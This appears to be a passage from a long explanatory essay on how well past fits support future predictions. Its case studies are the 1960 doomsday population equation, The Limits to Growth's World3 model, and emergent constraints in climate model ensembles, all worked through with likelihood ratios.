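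The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1. Suppose someone in 1960 gave the law a probability of 0.10, and gave B a probability of 0.9 if the law was true and practically zero if it was false. If a population at or ahead of the curve in 1975 had a probability of 0.9 under the law and 0.75 under its rivals, Serrin's result raised the probability of B only from 0.09 to about 0.11. These probabilities are invented, but it is hard to find plausible ones that give a much larger rise.

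### The growth rate turned down first

The theories' predictions about the growth rate diverged much earlier. The doomsday equation meant that growth had to keep speeding up, while an S-shaped curve meant that it had to slow down long before the population stopped rising.

Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) gives the years in which the world population passed 2 billion (1927), 4 billion (1974), 5 billion (1987) and 8 billion (2022). With these dates and a figure of about 3 billion for 1960, we can compare average yearly growth with the equation.

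| Period | Population (billions) | Actual growth | Growth on the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927–1960 | 2 to 3 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1960–1974 | 3 to 4 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1974–1987 | 4 to 5 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1987–2022 | 5 to 8 | 1.3% | 5.9% |

Population growth matched the equation before 1960, exceeded it for a while and then slowed down. Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster described the pattern correctly just as it stopped holding. The growth rate reached its highest point ever in the early 1960s, he said, though nobody knew it then.

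When Serrin published his check in 1975, the equation implied growth of 1.9% a year, which was about the same as the real rate. But the equation's rate had risen from 1.5% in 1960, while the real rate was falling from a peak of over 2%.

The error took another two decades to appear in the population total, because the total is the sum of all past growth. Fast growth in the 1960s had put the population above the equation's curve, and the curve did not catch up until about 1994, at roughly 5.6 billion. Anyone comparing only the totals would then have thought the equation more accurate than ever, although it implied growth of 3% a year, about twice the real rate. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to falter only around 1993. Population also keeps rising long after birth rates fall, because the large generations already born go on to have children. *Population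 Question Revisited* (Moffett, 1994) reports that the growth rate had peaked and dropped, but that the many young people in poorer countries kept total numbers climbing.

A direct test of the growth rate would have changed the 1975 calculation. Suppose that a falling growth rate had a probability of 0.1 if the law was true and 0.6 if it was false, and that this test was independent of Serrin's. The fall then lowers B from 0.11 to 0.02, which far outweighs the increase in B from the population level.

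In practice, a careful observer in 1975 should have changed their mind less than that, because growth rates are hard to measure. They come from subtracting one uncertain population figure from another. If the first figure is 1% too low and one from five years later is 1% too high, the annual growth rate comes out about 0.4 percentage points too high, an error as large as the whole decline at issue. The growth rate was the better test of the law, but it required good data or a few more years.

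### Fitting the past and predicting the future

Von Foerster and his colleagues didn't think they were extrapolating very far. Their data covered almost two thousand years, and extending them to 2026 added only 4%. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have used the equation and the evidence available to him to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

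But none of these was a real prediction, because von Foerster and his colleagues chose the form of the equation after seeing how the population had grown since Charlemagne's time, then adjusted three numbers in it (the date, the exponent and the overall scale) until it matched the data. Philosophers call this accommodation. The match is weaker evidence for the equation than a successful prediction would be, because von Foerster and his colleagues would have changed the equation if it hadn't matched.

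Other choices of the three numbers match the past too. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the equation, notes that an exponent of 1.17 and a doomsday in about 2100 also fit reasonably well. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* fitted a more complicated model and got 2052, give or take ten years. If the same history fits dates that far apart, it can't be strong evidence for any of them. A second calculation that gives the same date doesn't add much evidence if it uses the same law and similar data. In 1975, the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner also arrived at 2026. He assumed that growth was proportional to population and calculated that 54 years remained from 1972, as *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) recounts.

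The fit to past data was still evidence against theories that couldn't match the same data. If the population had always grown by 1.2% a year, its rate between 1927 and 1960, counting back from 3 billion would leave a single person alive in the second century AD. So growth must have sped up at some point. But past data couldn't distinguish a law of endless acceleration from an acceleration that would end.

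There was also good reason to expect the acceleration to end. The economic demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that the population grew because fewer children died, not because people had more of them. Saving more children speeds up growth only until nearly all of them survive, and by then parents usually want smaller families. This theory explains the same acceleration and predicts that it will stop. It is a rival explanation, like the wandering magnetic pole in the drift example, but a much more probable one. Spears says specialists understood this at the time.

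Data from after 1960 test the equation only if its three numbers stay as they were set in 1960. *Hominid evolution* (2010) reported that no significant deviation from the formula was yet clearly observable, but its version put doomsday in about 2040. For 2010, that version gives 8 billion people and the original gives 10.9 billion. The actual population was about 7 billion. A new date can be a sensible correction, but the years used to choose it no longer count as successful predictions.

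The same caution applies to the equation's replacements. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) confirms the old growth pattern for the past but predicts a peak in 2030 instead of an infinite population, about half a century before the peak in the United Nations' main projection. The paper uses population data up to 2023, so only later figures can show which is right.

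### Kremer, Roodman and the feedback behind the curve

The strongest defence of the equation is that it described a real process, even though the process didn't last. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer derived nearly the same law from two assumptions. One is that technology improves faster in a larger population, because more people have more ideas and everyone can use them. The other, from Thomas Malthus, is that when better technology produces more food, the population grows until food is scarce again. Together they make the population's growth rate proportional to its size. Kremer added that people have fewer children once they become rich enough, so his model allows for the slowdown after the 1960s.

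Kremer also tested the first assumption on evidence other than total world population. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off several populations from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger populations should have made more technological progress by the time European explorers reconnected them around 1500. As the theory predicts, Europe, Asia and Africa together were the most technologically advanced, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and then Tasmania. This evidence is modest because there are so few cases, and they differ greatly in climate, crops and animals. But if technology had nothing to do with population, there would be no reason to expect that order, so the result supports Kremer's first assumption more than another good fit to total population would.

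In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied similar mathematics to the value of everything the world produces, using estimates going back to 10,000 BC. His model includes random shocks, so it gives a range of possible futures instead of a single curve. Its median date for infinite output was 2047. Roodman treated this as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than a century of fairly steady growth suggests, not as a literal forecast, and noted that recent growth had been slower than the model would predict.

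*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* finds that world output between AD 1 and 1973 followed an even steeper curve than population. This fit gives the law only partly independent support, because output depends on the number of people producing it, and output estimates for early centuries rely heavily on population figures.

Kremer's two assumptions could each be true without the other, which makes the doomsday equation a bundled theory. The link from better technology to more people failed, but the link from more people to better technology may be as sound as before. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, told the Tiroler Tageszeitung (*Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*) that the equation's remarkable fit to history may well reflect feedback between population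 and technology, although that feedback couldn't keep growth accelerating indefinitely.

### Could AI restore the feedback?

For most of history, inventions produced more food and wealth, which led to more people, who produced more inventions. This loop broke when richer societies stopped having more children. Alexander (2019), in *1960: the year the singularity was cancelled*, argues that AI could repair it. If AI systems can do research, the money from new inventions could pay for more AI researchers, and the loop would no longer depend on birth rates. Alexander calls the essay very speculative and credits most of its good ideas to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

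The past fit gives this argument some support. The population record shows that growth accelerated for centuries while the loop was intact, so a large acceleration would have a precedent. If Kremer is right about why, restoring the loop could make growth accelerate again.

But the argument also assumes that AI systems can substitute well for human researchers. Population data from before 1960 are about equally probable whether or not this is true, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the data give essentially no evidence about this assumption.

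The fit also doesn't show how strong the new feedback would be. Growth reaches infinity in a finite time only if the growth rate keeps rising fast enough as the quantity grows. For human populations, the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population. With AI researchers, each discovery might make the next one so much harder to find that growth speeds up only a little, or not at all. Even feedback that starts out strong may weaken. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's curve as an approximation to a more general growth equation, valid only while the feedback is weak. As the population approaches the singularity, the feedback becomes strong and the approximation fails, so a good match in the early years gives little reason to trust the curve near its final date.

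The economist Javier Birchenall, who reviewed the equation in *Science* in October 2026, similarly thinks that today's rates of progress in AI may be real and important without leading inevitably to endless acceleration, Tiroler Tageszeitung reports. He applies the same caution to falling birth rates, which forecasters can extend just as mechanically to human extinction. These warnings don't rule out that AI could restore the feedback. To find out, researchers would have to measure whether more spending on AI produces proportionally more discoveries, and whether the economy shows the signs of acceleration that economists have proposed as tests.

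## The Limits to Growth: tracking the data before the predicted collapse

The doomsday equation was a single curve, so it had only one series of data to match. A model that matches many series at once may seem to deserve more trust. The best-known example is World3, the computer model of the world economy used in *The Limits to Growth* (1972). A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the model and wrote the book for the Club of Rome, an international think tank. They concluded that continued growth would end in a sharp fall in industrial output, food and population during the twenty-first century. Researchers have since compared World3 with up to fifty years of data, and some argue that the close match makes the collapse likely.

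### How World3 produces a collapse

World3 covers the years 1900 to 2100 and treats the world as one region. It has five connected parts: population, industrial capital (factories and machines), agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. The team set the model's parameters so that it roughly reproduced history from 1900 to 1970.

Two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more children, who later have children of their own, and more capital produces more output, part of which goes into more capital. Other loops hold growth back, but only after a delay. Pollution may take decades to harm health or crops, so it can rise far past a harmful level before anyone reacts. Growth then overshoots what the planet can support, and a decline follows.

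The book presented twelve scenarios. In the first, the standard run or "business as usual", people keep behaving as they did before 1970, and scarce resources cause a collapse. Extracting resources takes 5% of industrial capital until about half of them are gone. The share then climbs steeply, to 50% when 30% of the resources remain and 60% when 25% remain. That leaves too little capital to replace worn-out machines, so industrial output falls, and food production and health services fall with it. Industrial output per head drops sharply from about 2015, the death rate rises from about 2020, and from about 2030 the population shrinks by half a billion people a decade.

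Later comparisons also use three other scenarios:

- The double-resources scenario starts with twice the resources. Growth lasts longer, and pollution causes the collapse instead.
- The technology scenario adds very fast progress in recycling, farming and pollution control. In the 1972 version, collapse comes late in the century. In a version of World3 from 2004, there is only a moderate decline.
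- The stabilised-world scenario adds smaller families and a preference for health and education over material goods. It avoids the decline.

### The comparisons

In *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, Turner (2008) compared the scenarios with data from 1970 to 2000 on eight variables: population, birth rate, death rate, food per head, services per head, industrial output per head, remaining resources, and pollution. Turner used stand-ins for some of these, such as carbon dioxide for pollution. He measured the gap between scenario and data in 2000, the gap in their rates of change, and the typical gap over the whole period as a percentage of the observed average. On this last measure, the standard run was within 20% of the data for every variable except the death rate. The technology and stabilised-world scenarios matched the data much less closely.

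Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, extended the data to 2010 and again found that the standard run fitted best. He concluded that, judging by the comparison alone, the world economy and population appeared to be on the cusp of collapse. Smithsonian magazine's *Looking Back on the Limits of Growth* had described his earlier findings more bluntly, saying the world was "on track for disaster".

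The next comparison, Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021), gave a different result. It used the 2004 version of World3, added measures of human welfare and ecological footprint, and used data ending between 2015 and 2020. Herrington counted how often each scenario came closest to the data, allowing ties. The technology scenario scored 7, double resources 6, the standard run 4 and the stabilised world 3. Her master's thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth* (2020), written under the name Branderhorst, repeated the count for the 1972 scenarios. The standard run came closest on only three variables, down from six in Turner's 2014 comparison.

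Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the model by having a computer vary 35 parameters to fit eight data series, most covering fifty years. Their overall measure of misfit fell from 0.332 for the standard run to 0.272, and the adjusted model collapses between 2024 and 2030 because resources run short. They also found that the standard run fitted slightly better than the double resources scenario, which had a misfit of 0.347. Herrington had found that double resources fitted better, using the same version of World3 and similar data.

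More recent work adds little to these comparisons. In *50 years after the Limits to Growth report*, Kallis and Hickel (2025) find growing evidence that endless growth is incompatible with planetary wellbeing, but this is a literature review, and its claim is much broader than the standard run's predictions. The blog post *Limits to Growth Update* describes a check by Berndt Warm, who uses motor vehicle production as a stand-in for industrial output and finds that production per head is flattening.

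### The divergence point

The *divergence point* of two scenarios is when they start to predict noticeably different observations. Whether a difference is noticeable depends on how accurate the data and the model are. Turner and Herrington both treat a gap of up to 20% in a variable's level as within normal uncertainty.

All the turning points in the book's scenarios come after 2000, although critics have often claimed that it predicted collapse by then and was therefore wrong. The absence of a collapse in 2000 was no evidence against the book, and for the same reason, growth up to then was little evidence that the predicted collapse would come.

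Herrington's figures show how close the scenarios still were in her latest data. The table gives the percentage by which each scenario is above or below the observed value. Where she used more than one series for a variable, the table gives both results or the range.

| Variable | Double resources (collapse) | Technology (moderate decline) | Stabilised world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | −5 | −5 | −11 |
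| Birth rate | −10 | −10 | −22 |
| Death rate | 8 | 6 | 11 |
| Food per head | −14 | −12 | −10 |
| Industrial output per head | −7 and 13 | −6 and 13 | −9 and 2 |
| Services per head | 10 to 13 | 10 to 13 | 18 to 22 |
| Pollution (plastic, carbon dioxide) | −20 and 65 | −20 and 64 | −19 and 68 |
| Resources | −15 to 15 | −15 to 16 | −15 to 16 |
| Human welfare | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Ecological footprint | 19 | 18 | 13 |

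The collapsing scenario and the stabilised world never differ by more than 12 percentage points. We can turn this into a rough likelihood ratio. Suppose that the errors of a correct scenario follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20%, which is about the size of the misses in the double-resources column. For the birth rate, the ratio in favour of collapse is then

exp[(22² − 10²) / (2 × 20²)] = 1.6

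Multiplying the ratios for all ten variables, averaging where a variable has several series, gives a combined ratio of about 2.2. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely would go from 50% to 69%. Without carbon dioxide, which every scenario misses by more than 60%, the typical error falls to about 12% and the combined ratio rises to about 4. Both ratios are probably too high, because the calculation treats the variables' errors as independent.

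Even this modest support comes entirely from the birth rate and services. Without them, the ratio of 2.2 falls to about 1. But the stabilised world has low birth rates and generous services because the scenario assumes that people choose them from 2002 onwards. The data show that people didn't, or not to that extent, which is little evidence of whether a collapse will follow.

For the double resources scenario against the technology scenario, the same calculation gives 0.8, which is very slight evidence against collapse. So the data could hardly distinguish a collapse from a moderate decline.

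The 1972 scenarios diverged much earlier. By 2000, pollution was 55% below the observed level in the stabilised world and 15% above it in the standard run. On the same assumptions, the pollution figures alone give a ratio of about 33 in favour of the standard run. Turner was therefore right that the data favoured it over the other two scenarios he tested.

However, both of those scenarios assumed sweeping changes that the world never made, such as cutting the pollution from production to a quarter of its 1970 level. Suppose a doctor draws two charts of a patient's future health, one if he keeps smoking and one if he stops. If he keeps smoking, we know which chart applies, but not whether it is accurate. Similarly, Turner's data show that the world continued without major reforms, but not that doing so leads to collapse.

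To test that, we need a rival theory that predicts the same behaviour before 2000 but no collapse afterwards. The economists Carl Kaysen and Robert Solow proposed one almost immediately. They argued that scarcity would raise prices, which would push companies to find substitutes and better technology. (Herrington replies that taxes still don't reflect the full social cost of pollution and depletion.) Kaysen and Solow's theory also allows decades of growth in population, food and industry, so its likelihood ratio against the standard run was probably close to 1 before the turn. All four comparisons rank World3's scenarios only against one another, not against such a rival.

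### The parts that act late

World3 is a bundled theory, because its account of growth could be right even if its account of collapse is wrong. The data up to 2000 mainly tested the account of growth.

The collapse in the standard run depends on resource extraction taking up a growing share of capital. Turner estimated that between 76% and 91% of the world's original energy resources remained in 2000. At those levels the model still assigns only 5% of capital to extraction, so the later, steep rise in that share had no effect on the output he was testing.

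In 2000, pollution was about three times its 1970 level in the standard run, and somewhat less in the data. In World3, pollution has to reach forty times its 1970 level before it cuts life expectancy by 10%. At the level reached in 2000, it cuts life expectancy by about 0.2%. If the modellers had made pollution twice as harmful or harmless, the fit up to 2000 would have been almost the same.

In his 2014 paper, Turner tries to check directly how much capital extraction takes. He cites estimates that oil yields ten to twenty times the energy used to produce it, so 5% to 10% of the energy goes back into extraction. If machines in the oil industry use about as much energy as machines elsewhere, extraction also takes 5% to 10% of capital. That agrees with World3's figure for when half the resource is gone.

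This is better evidence for the collapse than another good fit to population, because it concerns the mechanism that would cause the collapse. But it covers only the beginning of the rise. The collapse requires the share to keep rising to 50% or more, which nobody has observed for the world economy.

Turner also tried a different curve, on which new technology keeps extraction cheap until only about a tenth of the resource remains. The collapse came one to two decades later and was steeper. So the exact shape of the curve affects the date of the collapse but doesn't determine whether it happens, as long as the resource is limited. Turner notes that replacing fossil fuels with renewable energy would be roughly the same as having unlimited resources in World3. Growth in the model would then run into other limits, such as pollution.

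### Does a match on many variables test the whole model?

Turner's main defence is that World3's parts are too closely connected to be tested one at a time. Industry affects farming, farming affects health, and health affects population, so a serious flaw anywhere should spread and spoil the match with the data elsewhere. He also argues that the team had to make all the outputs reasonable at once, which limited how freely it could choose parameters.

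This is a good argument about the parts of the model that were already active. If World3's equations for how investment creates capital had been badly wrong, its figures for food and services would probably have been wrong too. But a mistake in the steep part of the extraction curve can't affect its other figures until the model reaches that part.

Errors can stay hidden even in active parts of the model. In the standard run, the birth rate for 2000 was 15% too high and the death rate 40% too high, yet the population was almost exactly right because the two errors cancelled out. The eight matches also aren't independent, because food, services and industrial output are all amounts per head and so depend on the population figure.

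Smooth trends are also easy to match. Turner describes most of the series as roughly quadratic curves, which bend gently in one direction. A quadratic curve has only three adjustable numbers, and he set most of the series equal to the model's output in 1970, which removes one of them. Extending the trends of the 1960s, with a little slowing, might have matched the data about as well. Without comparing World3 with that simpler method, we can't tell how much of the match to credit to the model.

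Nebel and colleagues had 35 parameters to adjust, but they reduced the model's misfit by only 18%, and food and human welfare fitted worse than before. Some of the new values are implausible. The delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116, and the share of potential workers in the labour force rose from 75% to 102%. A share can't exceed 100%, so that value is probably compensating for an error elsewhere.

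They also write that the model's connections are "only valid for the rising edge", because people would reorganise the economy during a collapse, so they advise against drawing conclusions from the curves after the turning points. On that view, a good fit during growth may support a warning that growth will end, but it is little evidence of how deep or fast the decline would be.

### Observations that would separate the scenarios

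The rates of change diverge before the levels do, as they did for the doomsday equation. In Herrington's latest data, industrial output per head was still rising, while in the standard run it had almost stopped growing. But it had almost stopped growing in the stabilised world too, so an end to industrial growth is poor evidence of collapse. Warm's finding about vehicles is weak evidence for the same reason. A better test is whether output then falls and brings food and health down with it.

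| Observation | If a collapse is coming | If not | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial output per head | Falls sharply | Levels off or keeps rising | From about 2015 in the standard run, 2024–2030 in the recalibrated model |
| Death rate | Rises steeply and stays high | Rises slightly at most | From about 2020 |
| Capital used for extraction | Takes a quickly growing share | Stays near today's share | From about 2030, on Turner's lower estimate of resources |
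| Population | Falls by about half a billion a decade | Keeps growing or levels off | From about 2030 |

The standard run has already missed its first date. Nebel and colleagues found that industrial growth had slowed by 2023 but saw no turning point yet. *The Limits to Growth* had warned against reading the dates too precisely, so a delay of a few years counts only slightly against the model. But if the dates can slip by a decade or two, a match with a particular date is also weaker evidence for the model.

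All four of Herrington's scenarios had food per head falling by the end of her data, but the real figure was still rising. Since all four were wrong, this doesn't help us choose between them, but it does count against the model that produced them.

Some figures changed direction at about the time the model predicted. The death rate rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964, and the United Nations' index of human development began to fall after 2019. Nebel and colleagues count the fall in the index as a sign of the predicted turn. But World3 doesn't include pandemics, and Covid-19 would have raised the death rate whether or not the model was right. To support the standard run, death rates would have to stay high after the pandemic while food and health services shrank.

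Population is the clearest test, because the figures are fairly reliable and the forecasts differ widely. In the standard run, population falls from about 2030, decades before the United Nations expects it to peak. The recalibrated model should be testable even sooner, because it predicts a collapse by 2030.

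## Climate models: measuring the link between a tested and an untested prediction

World3 is a single model, so nobody could measure how well its accuracy in early years predicts its accuracy in later ones. Climate scientists have dozens of models, which give different results for both the present and the future. If the models that simulate a higher value for something observable today also predict a higher value for some future change, measuring today's value narrows the forecast. Climate scientists call such a relationship an *emergent constraint*.

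The observable quantity is the tested prediction A, and the future change is the open prediction B. Researchers usually have to guess the probabilities in the two-theory transfer formula. With enough models, they can instead calculate the link between A and B and check whether it holds in models they didn't use to calculate it.

### From many models to a narrower forecast

The method has four steps:

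1. Researchers collect an *ensemble*, a set of models that have all simulated the same conditions. Most ensembles come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which publishes results from modelling groups around the world.
2. They plot each model as a point, with the observable quantity x along the bottom and the future quantity y up the side, and fit a straight line through the points.
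3. They measure x in the real world.
4. They read the forecast off the line at the measured x, with a range that depends on how far the models scatter around the line.

The correlation r between x and y determines how much this helps. Suppose that x and y follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions), with means μx and μy and standard deviations σx and σy. Once x is known exactly, y has

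mean = μy + r × (σy/σx) × (x − μx)

standard deviation = σy × √(1 − r²)

A share r² of the variance in y is associated with x, leaving 1 − r². The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it shrinks to √(1 − r²) times its original value.

| Correlation r | r² | Spread removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 56% |
| 0.96 | 0.92 | 72% |

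If x and y have a correlation of 0.5 across the models, measuring x leaves 87% of the spread in the forecast for y. The measurement can still shift the middle of the forecast substantially. If the measured x is one standard deviation above the models' average, the middle of the forecast for y rises by half a standard deviation.

Real measurements have errors, which weaken the constraint. If the error in x has a standard deviation half as large as the models' spread in x, a correlation of 0.9 removes 41% of the spread in y instead of 56%. A small ensemble adds more uncertainty, because the line itself could be wrong. Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, set out the usual correction. If s is the typical scatter around the line and M is the number of models, the variance of the forecast at x is

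s² × [1 + 1/M + (x − mean x)² / sum of (each model's x − mean x)²]

The last term grows as the real world's x moves away from the models' average, into a range with fewer models to fit the line to.

### Snow and reflected sunlight

The best-supported example is the snow albedo feedback. Albedo is the share of sunlight that a surface reflects. Snow reflects more sunlight than the ground underneath, so when warming melts the snow, the ground absorbs more heat and warms further. The strength of this feedback varied by a factor of three across the models of the time, and nobody had the roughly one century of observations needed to test it directly.

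But snow also melts every spring. Hall and Qu (2006), in *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback*, calculated how much the albedo of northern land falls per degree of warming in each of 17 models, first between April and May and then between the twentieth and twenty-second centuries. Across the models, the two values had a correlation of about 0.96 (r² = 0.92). The fitted line also had a slope close to one, so a model's spring value was almost the same as its value for climate change.

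Nearly twenty years of satellite data gave the real spring value of the feedback. Three models came very close to it, eleven made the feedback too weak, and three made it too strong. If the measurement were exact and the real world fell on the models' line, the measurement would remove 72% of the spread among the models.

Hall and Qu were more cautious, because the satellites measured reflection in a single band of visible light and researchers had to convert this into a figure for all sunlight. The conversion could be wrong, but the weakest models would be right only if the measured fall in albedo from April to May were twice the true one.

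The correlation also makes physical sense, because snow cover adjusts quickly to temperature and so responds to a warmer April in much the same way whether the season or a century of carbon dioxide caused the warming. Hall and Qu's preliminary results suggested that much of the disagreement among models came from how bright the modellers had made deep snow. If a model's snow is too dull, it contrasts less with bare ground, so the feedback is too weak both in spring and under climate change. As with the geologist who was already certain of drift, observing the spring feedback helps determine an unknown quantity within a theory that isn't in doubt.

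In *Assessing prior emergent constraints on surface albedo feedback in CMIP6*, Thackeray repeated the test on a later generation of models and found that the relationship still held. But the models disagreed about as much as before, so modellers hadn't yet used the constraint to correct them. The retest confirms the link between A and B in new models, which is good evidence for B, but no one has yet observed the twenty-second-century snow that would show whether B is true.

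### Searching for a link to climate sensitivity

Snow is only one influence on the climate, and most attempts at emergent constraints have tried to estimate a broader quantity, *equilibrium climate sensitivity*, which is how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. A 1979 American report estimated it at between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave the same range more than thirty years later.

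Climate models contain so many quantities that it is easy to find some that correlate with climate sensitivity by chance. Caldwell, Bretherton and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical significance of climate sensitivity predictors obtained by data mining*, used a computer to search 41,741 quantities in 28 models for such correlations. The quantities came from 48 variables, such as humidity and cloud, at different latitudes, heights and seasons.

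If the 28 models were independent, a quantity unrelated to sensitivity would have about a 1 in 30,000 chance of a correlation with it stronger than 0.7 in either direction, so a search through 41,741 unrelated quantities would find one or two by luck on average. With only ten models, the chance is about 1 in 40, and the same search would find about a thousand.

Caldwell and his co-authors found more strong correlations than chance seemed to explain. But when they accounted for how closely some of the models were related, they found no more than they would expect from random data. None of the 41,741 quantities could be shown to predict sensitivity.

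A correlation found by searching is weaker evidence for a link than one found after proposing a mechanism, because its likelihood ratio is lower. If someone proposes a mechanism first and then finds a correlation of 0.8, that result strongly supports the link, since it would be very unlikely if the mechanism didn't exist. If someone searches thousands of quantities and reports the best one, a strong correlation was likely whether or not a mechanism exists, so the ratio is close to 1. A whole field can search like this without anyone intending to, because researchers publish strong correlations and rarely mention weak ones.

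### Checking the proposed mechanisms

A convincing explanation for a correlation can also be wrong. *Evaluating Emergent Constraints on Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity* (Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein, 2017) examined whether the correlations behind 19 published constraints came from the processes their proposers had in mind.

They split each model's sensitivity into contributions from clouds, snow and ice, water vapour and so on. The correlation between an observable x and sensitivity is then a sum over these contributions:

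r(x, sensitivity) = sum of [σ(contribution) / σ(sensitivity)] × r(x, contribution)

If a constraint is supposed to work through low clouds, most of its correlation should come from the term for sunlight reflected by clouds. For constraints that were supposed to depend on a particular part of the world, the correlation was similarly split by region.

Only four of the 19 constraints passed all their tests. Six were judged not credible, three were called ambiguous, and another six couldn't be tested because nobody had given a clear mechanism for them. One of the ambiguous constraints used the width of the tropical circulation in the southern hemisphere. Its proposers had attributed the correlation to clouds at the edge of that circulation. Those clouds did contribute, but most of the correlation came from elsewhere.

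Five of the constraints were old enough to test on models that their proposers hadn't seen, and four of these lost their strong correlation. One that never became convincing used the temperature difference between summer and winter. Its correlation with warming from carbon dioxide was 0.4 in an early ensemble, −0.36 in a later one and 0.35 in the one after that, even though a link seems plausible. Seasonal temperature depends on many things, and some of the processes that affect long-term warming, such as changes in ocean circulation, take longer than a season. Snow works better because the same fast process dominates on both seasonal and long-term timescales.

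### Retesting on the next generation

In 2020 Schlund and his co-authors calculated 11 published constraints on sensitivity for both CMIP5, the ensemble behind most of the original studies, and the newer CMIP6. Nobody had used CMIP6 to derive any of these constraints. The table compares their results with the earlier verdicts of Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein.

| Observable quantity | Earlier verdict | r² in CMIP5 | r² in CMIP6 |
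|---|---|---|---|
| Response of low clouds' reflectivity to sea temperature | Credible | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Seasonal response of low cloud cover to sea temperature | Credible | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Large-scale mixing of the lower atmosphere | Credible | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Small-scale mixing of the lower atmosphere | Not credible | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Both kinds of mixing added together | Not credible | 0.41 | 0.16 |
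| Year-to-year variation in global temperature | Ambiguous | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Extent of the southern tropical circulation | Ambiguous | 0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Cloud cover in the tropics against southern mid-latitudes | Untestable | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Errors in tropical humidity at different heights | Untestable | 0.08 | 0.05, slope reversed |
| Errors in rainfall over the south-eastern Pacific | Untestable | 0.33 | below 0.01 |
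| Errors in humidity over the tropical Pacific | Not examined | 0.24 | 0.06 |

Eight of the 11 constraints passed a conventional test of significance in CMIP5, and five passed in CMIP6, which is still far more than chance would produce. But a significant correlation can be too weak to help much. Four of the five that passed in CMIP6 had an r² between 0.12 and 0.18, so even an exact observation would remove only 6% to 9% of the spread.

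The fifth, the seasonal response of low clouds, varied widely. With the CMIP5 models that its proposers had used, r² was 0.38. Adding 11 more models from the same generation reduced it to 0.05, and in CMIP6 it rose to 0.62, the highest of all. A single ensemble is a poor guide to a link's strength when the result depends this much on the choice of models.

Schlund and colleagues also report that the constrained ranges for sensitivity became 51% wider on average. Most of the widening comes from greater disagreement among the models. The standard deviation of sensitivity in their lists of models rose by almost half, from about 0.74 degrees in CMIP5 to 1.08 in CMIP6. The fall in r² is better evidence that the links themselves weakened. Without the erratic constraint, the average r² fell from 0.27 to 0.07, so an exact observation would have removed about 15% of the spread in the older models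 and 4% in the newer ones.

Some of the original correlations may have been due to chance. The models may also have begun to disagree about different things. In CMIP5 they disagreed mostly about low clouds in the subtropics, and most of the constraints targeted such clouds. In CMIP6, clouds over the Southern Ocean account for part of the very high sensitivities.

A simple case shows how this weakens a constraint. Suppose a model's sensitivity is the sum of two unrelated parts, one from subtropical clouds and one from everything else, and an observation determines the cloud part exactly. If the standard deviations are 0.6 degrees for clouds and 0.4 for everything else, r² is 0.69 and the observation removes 45% of the spread in sensitivity. If the standard deviation for everything else grows to 0.9 degrees, r² falls to 0.31 and the observation removes only 17%. We still learn just as much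 about subtropical clouds, but most of the spread in sensitivity now comes from everything else. Schlund and his co-authors therefore recommend treating most of these constraints as evidence about the processes they target rather than about sensitivity as a whole.

The table gives little evidence that checking the mechanism predicted which constraints would hold up in CMIP6. Two of the three constraints judged credible passed the test, but so did both of those judged not credible. These are too few cases to settle whether such checks work, but they do show that a plausible mechanism is no guarantee. The constraint from year-to-year temperature variation lost almost all its correlation, even though it was backed by a general physical theory relating a system's natural fluctuations to its response to a lasting push. *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints* (Williamson, Cox and colleagues,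 2024) investigates why this constraint works for CMIP5 and not CMIP6. Peter Cox was one of the people who first proposed it.

The stronger reasons for preferring relationships with known mechanisms are that the correlation behind the snow constraint, which has a simple mechanism, held up, and that a search can easily produce correlations by chance. Simpson (2021) recommends checking that a relationship has a plausible mechanism, that the mechanism operates in the models, and that the relationship holds in models or experiments that weren't used to find it.

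### Models that share code

All these tests count each model as a data point, but many models are closely related. Modelling groups borrow components from one another and often submit several versions of their own model. CMIP6 includes four versions of a model called CESM2, with sensitivities of 4.75, 4.79, 5.14 and 5.16 degrees. These four versions provide much less evidence than four models that separate groups built from scratch.

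According to earlier work cited by Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein, between a quarter and a half of the CMIP5 models in one analysis were functionally redundant. Suppose that 28 models show a correlation of 0.5. A graph of their results doesn't reveal how many of the models are independent. A correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 0.7% of the time if all 28 are independent, but about 7% of the time if half are effectively copies and only 14 are independent.

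New generations of models also reuse code from old ones. A correlation that exists only because of shared code could persist in the next generation, so a correlation's persistence is weaker evidence than it seems. Its disappearance is more informative, because a correlation that disappears even among models similar to the originals was probably fragile.

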